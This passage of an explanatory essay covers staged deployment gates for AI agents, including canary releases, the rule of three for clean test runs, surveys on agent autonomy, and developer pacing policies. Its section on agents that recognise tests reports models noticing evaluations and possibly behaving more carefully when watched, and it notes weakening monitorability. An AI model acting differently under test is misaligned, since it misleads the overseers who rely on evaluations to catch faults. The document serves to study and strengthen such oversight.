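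Software companies use a faster method called a canary release. They send perhaps 1% of users to the new version and compare its crashes and delays with those of the old one. If the new version performs well, they move to 10% of users and then to everyone. If it performs worse, a program switches users back within minutes. Unlike a drug company, they can do this for every small update.

Switching back to the old program doesn't recover a refund from a stranger's bank account or unsend an email. The agent's faults are also harder to detect. A monitoring program can count crashes, but a wrong refund looks like a correct one until someone reads the case. Limiting the number of users may not limit the damage either, because an agent that serves 1% of customers but can write to the whole order database can delete everybody's orders. The shop therefore has to restrict what the agent can reach as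 well as how many customers it serves.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent has no serious breaches in testing, a simple formula gives the highest rate of breaches that would still be plausible. Call the true rate *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

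(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. After 30,000, it is about 0.01%. If the true rate were above the bound, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a breach.

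| Clean requests | Upper bound on the rate | Time needed at 50 a day | Time needed at 2,000 a day | Breaches still plausible in full production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 days | Under 4 hours | 20 a day |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 40 days | 1 day | 3 a day |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 300 days | 7.5 days | 2 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 days | 15 days | 1 every 5 days |

The shop's original pilot handled 2,000 requests over 40 working days. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the agent could still plausibly commit three serious breaches a day in production. A small pilot collects evidence about such breaches too slowly, which is the main reason to run the agent in shadow on every request first.

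A single breach raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need about 474 runs to support the same 1%. If engineers fix the fault, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent and the fix may have broken something else.

Repeated runs can also inflate the count. Running 300 requests 100 times each gives 30,000 runs. These are good evidence about those 300 requests, but they won't reveal a problem with gift cards if none of the requests involves one.

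The 3/*n* bound assumes that checkers notice every breach. If they catch only 80% of them, it rises to 3.75/*n*. Checking 15,000 decisions carefully, at two minutes each, takes 500 hours. For some breaches a program can do most of the checking, for example by comparing the address in every reply with the customer's own.

Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the kind of requests tested. Suppose the shop collects its 30,000 clean requests in autumn, and in January 5% of requests are for unwanted presents returned by someone other than the buyer. If the agent makes a serious mistake in a tenth of those, its overall rate is 0.5%, or 50 times the bound.

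Testing alone can't provide enough evidence about very rare disasters. The American aviation regulator's target, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three billion clean hours, or about 342 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore also have to analyse the design and add backups so that one failure can't bring down the plane. Anthropic's hacking tests show the same problem on a smaller scale. The company's first search found three incidents in 141,000 records. If they were spread evenly, a gate that required 30,000 clean runs would have missed all three about half the time.

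### Agents that may recognise a test

The rule of three also relies on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of the most capable models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested.

Suppose an agent recognises 270 of 300 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but commits a serious breach in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Only the other 30 tests are informative, and the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If they are, the testers would report an upper bound of 1% on the breach rate, but 30 informative tests support a bound of close to 10%.

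Nobody knows how large this effect is in current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged from the results that awareness of being tested had shaped a definite choice in 43% of the test records. The share for three earlier models was between 32 and 36%. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The change could be harmless, for example if the model only mentions that a customer seems invented. But the model could also be more careful when it suspects a test, which would make a safety gate based on those tests too easy to pass.

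Shadow running reduces the problem because the requests come from real customers and include their spelling mistakes, but it may not eliminate it, since an agent might notice that its refunds never reach the bank. Limited exposure is the first stage in which the agent acts alone and its actions have real effects, which is a good reason not to skip it even when earlier results are good.

Companies often use a second language model to read a live agent's actions and written reasoning, and to block anything harmful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring work and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the shop relies on such a monitor, it should retest the monitor whenever it changes the agent's model.

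### What companies and governments do now

Some companies already let AI agents change live systems without human review, but a growing share expect to keep human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of readers and panel members by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The August figure includes 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still preparing. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

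A fall of 19 points in one month is surprisingly large. The two surveys questioned different groups of self-selected people. The August group had more senior buyers, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among them, from 88% to 61%. The August figures come from only about 118 people, and VentureBeat's readers may not be typical, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

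In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Like Sinch's rollback figure, this is a share of organisations, not agents. Still, passing the tests is often not enough. Respondents seem to have concluded this without giving up on testing, since the share using OpenAI's testing tools nearly doubled over the same month, from 31% to 59%.

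AI developers have begun to set rules for their own use of new models. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

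A two-week waiting period falls short of a full gate because the research can begin on the fifteenth day regardless of what anyone has found. It is useful only if people test the model during those two weeks and can extend the wait. Two of Anthropic's other measures are closer to gates. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also postponed training its next model until January, and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, though Anthropic itself judges that progress.

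Outside evaluators can make such decisions more credible if they see enough evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. They received more than a thousand complete records of what agents did and wrote. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but METR stated at the top that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except in cases noted in the text. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its staff also acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting.

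The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders should investigate serious incidents. They would trace the behaviour to its cause, which may lie in the model's training, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably fix it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The shop could use a simpler version, in which an agent that leaked an address doesn't restart until someone outside the project has found out why.

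Among government rules, AISI's three conditions apply before a test, but only to AISI's own work. The British consumer guidance described earlier gives shops a strong reason to build gates but doesn't specify where to put them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law that would go further for the most advanced models, requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, so the assessments would cover experiments as well as releases.

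### Delay, formality and competition

Gates postpone benefits as well as harm. Seven and a half days of shadow running would cost the shop roughly £22,000 in savings if the agent turned out to be fine. Delay can be much worse in medicine, where patients may die while a good warning system waits for approval. Amodei cites AI's benefits as one reason not to stop developing it altogether.

The delay that gates cause is a good reason to match them to the risk. An agent that suggests product descriptions to an editor can skip most of the five stages, while one that changes bank details should go through all of them. Gates can also save time, because many pilots stall when nobody has to make a decision. With a gate, it is clear who decides, when, and what evidence is enough. Without a figure such as 15,000 clean requests, a nervous manager can keep extending the pilot.

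A more serious worry is that gates become formalities. For example, EY's *Independent Expert Report* (2022) approved the review programme for the blockchain project at ASX, the Australian exchange, on condition that ASX followed three recommendations. One was to consider adding reviews at the major milestones. The programme included many reviews, but none would combine the findings to decide whether the project was ready for its next phase, so none was a gate in the full sense. The scope of some future reviews was described in only one sentence.

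Writing down the criteria helps, as does giving the decision to someone who won't be blamed for a late launch. Neither is foolproof, because managers can rewrite criteria, and Phoenix's executives chose the questions for their own outside review. A company can test its gate by submitting an agent with a known serious fault and seeing whether anyone stops it. It can also count how many agents are refused. If 20 in a row have passed, either the teams prepare extremely well or the gate isn't working, and the test would help show which.

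Competition is the hardest problem, at least for AI developers. Anthropic chose 14 days although its chief executive had recommended at least 60, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. If only one company waits, it may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

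Amodei replies that good practice can also spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account and hard to check. Practices that take little time will also spread more easily than ones that take months. Amodei seems to accept that setting an example isn't enough, since he also wants a law that would bind every American developer.

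In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that even a national law would be enough. He argues that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably take an international agreement. If he is right, a 14-day wait is far too short to achieve that, though it could still give staff time to catch a dangerous fault in a particular model.

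The shop's position is easier because its gates take months, and the agent works under supervision for most of that time. A rival that launches in the spring also gains little if it has to withdraw its agent in the summer. Under competitive pressure, the managers could still be tempted to skip limited exposure before the January rush, when the savings would be largest and the clerks would have the least time to notice mistakes.
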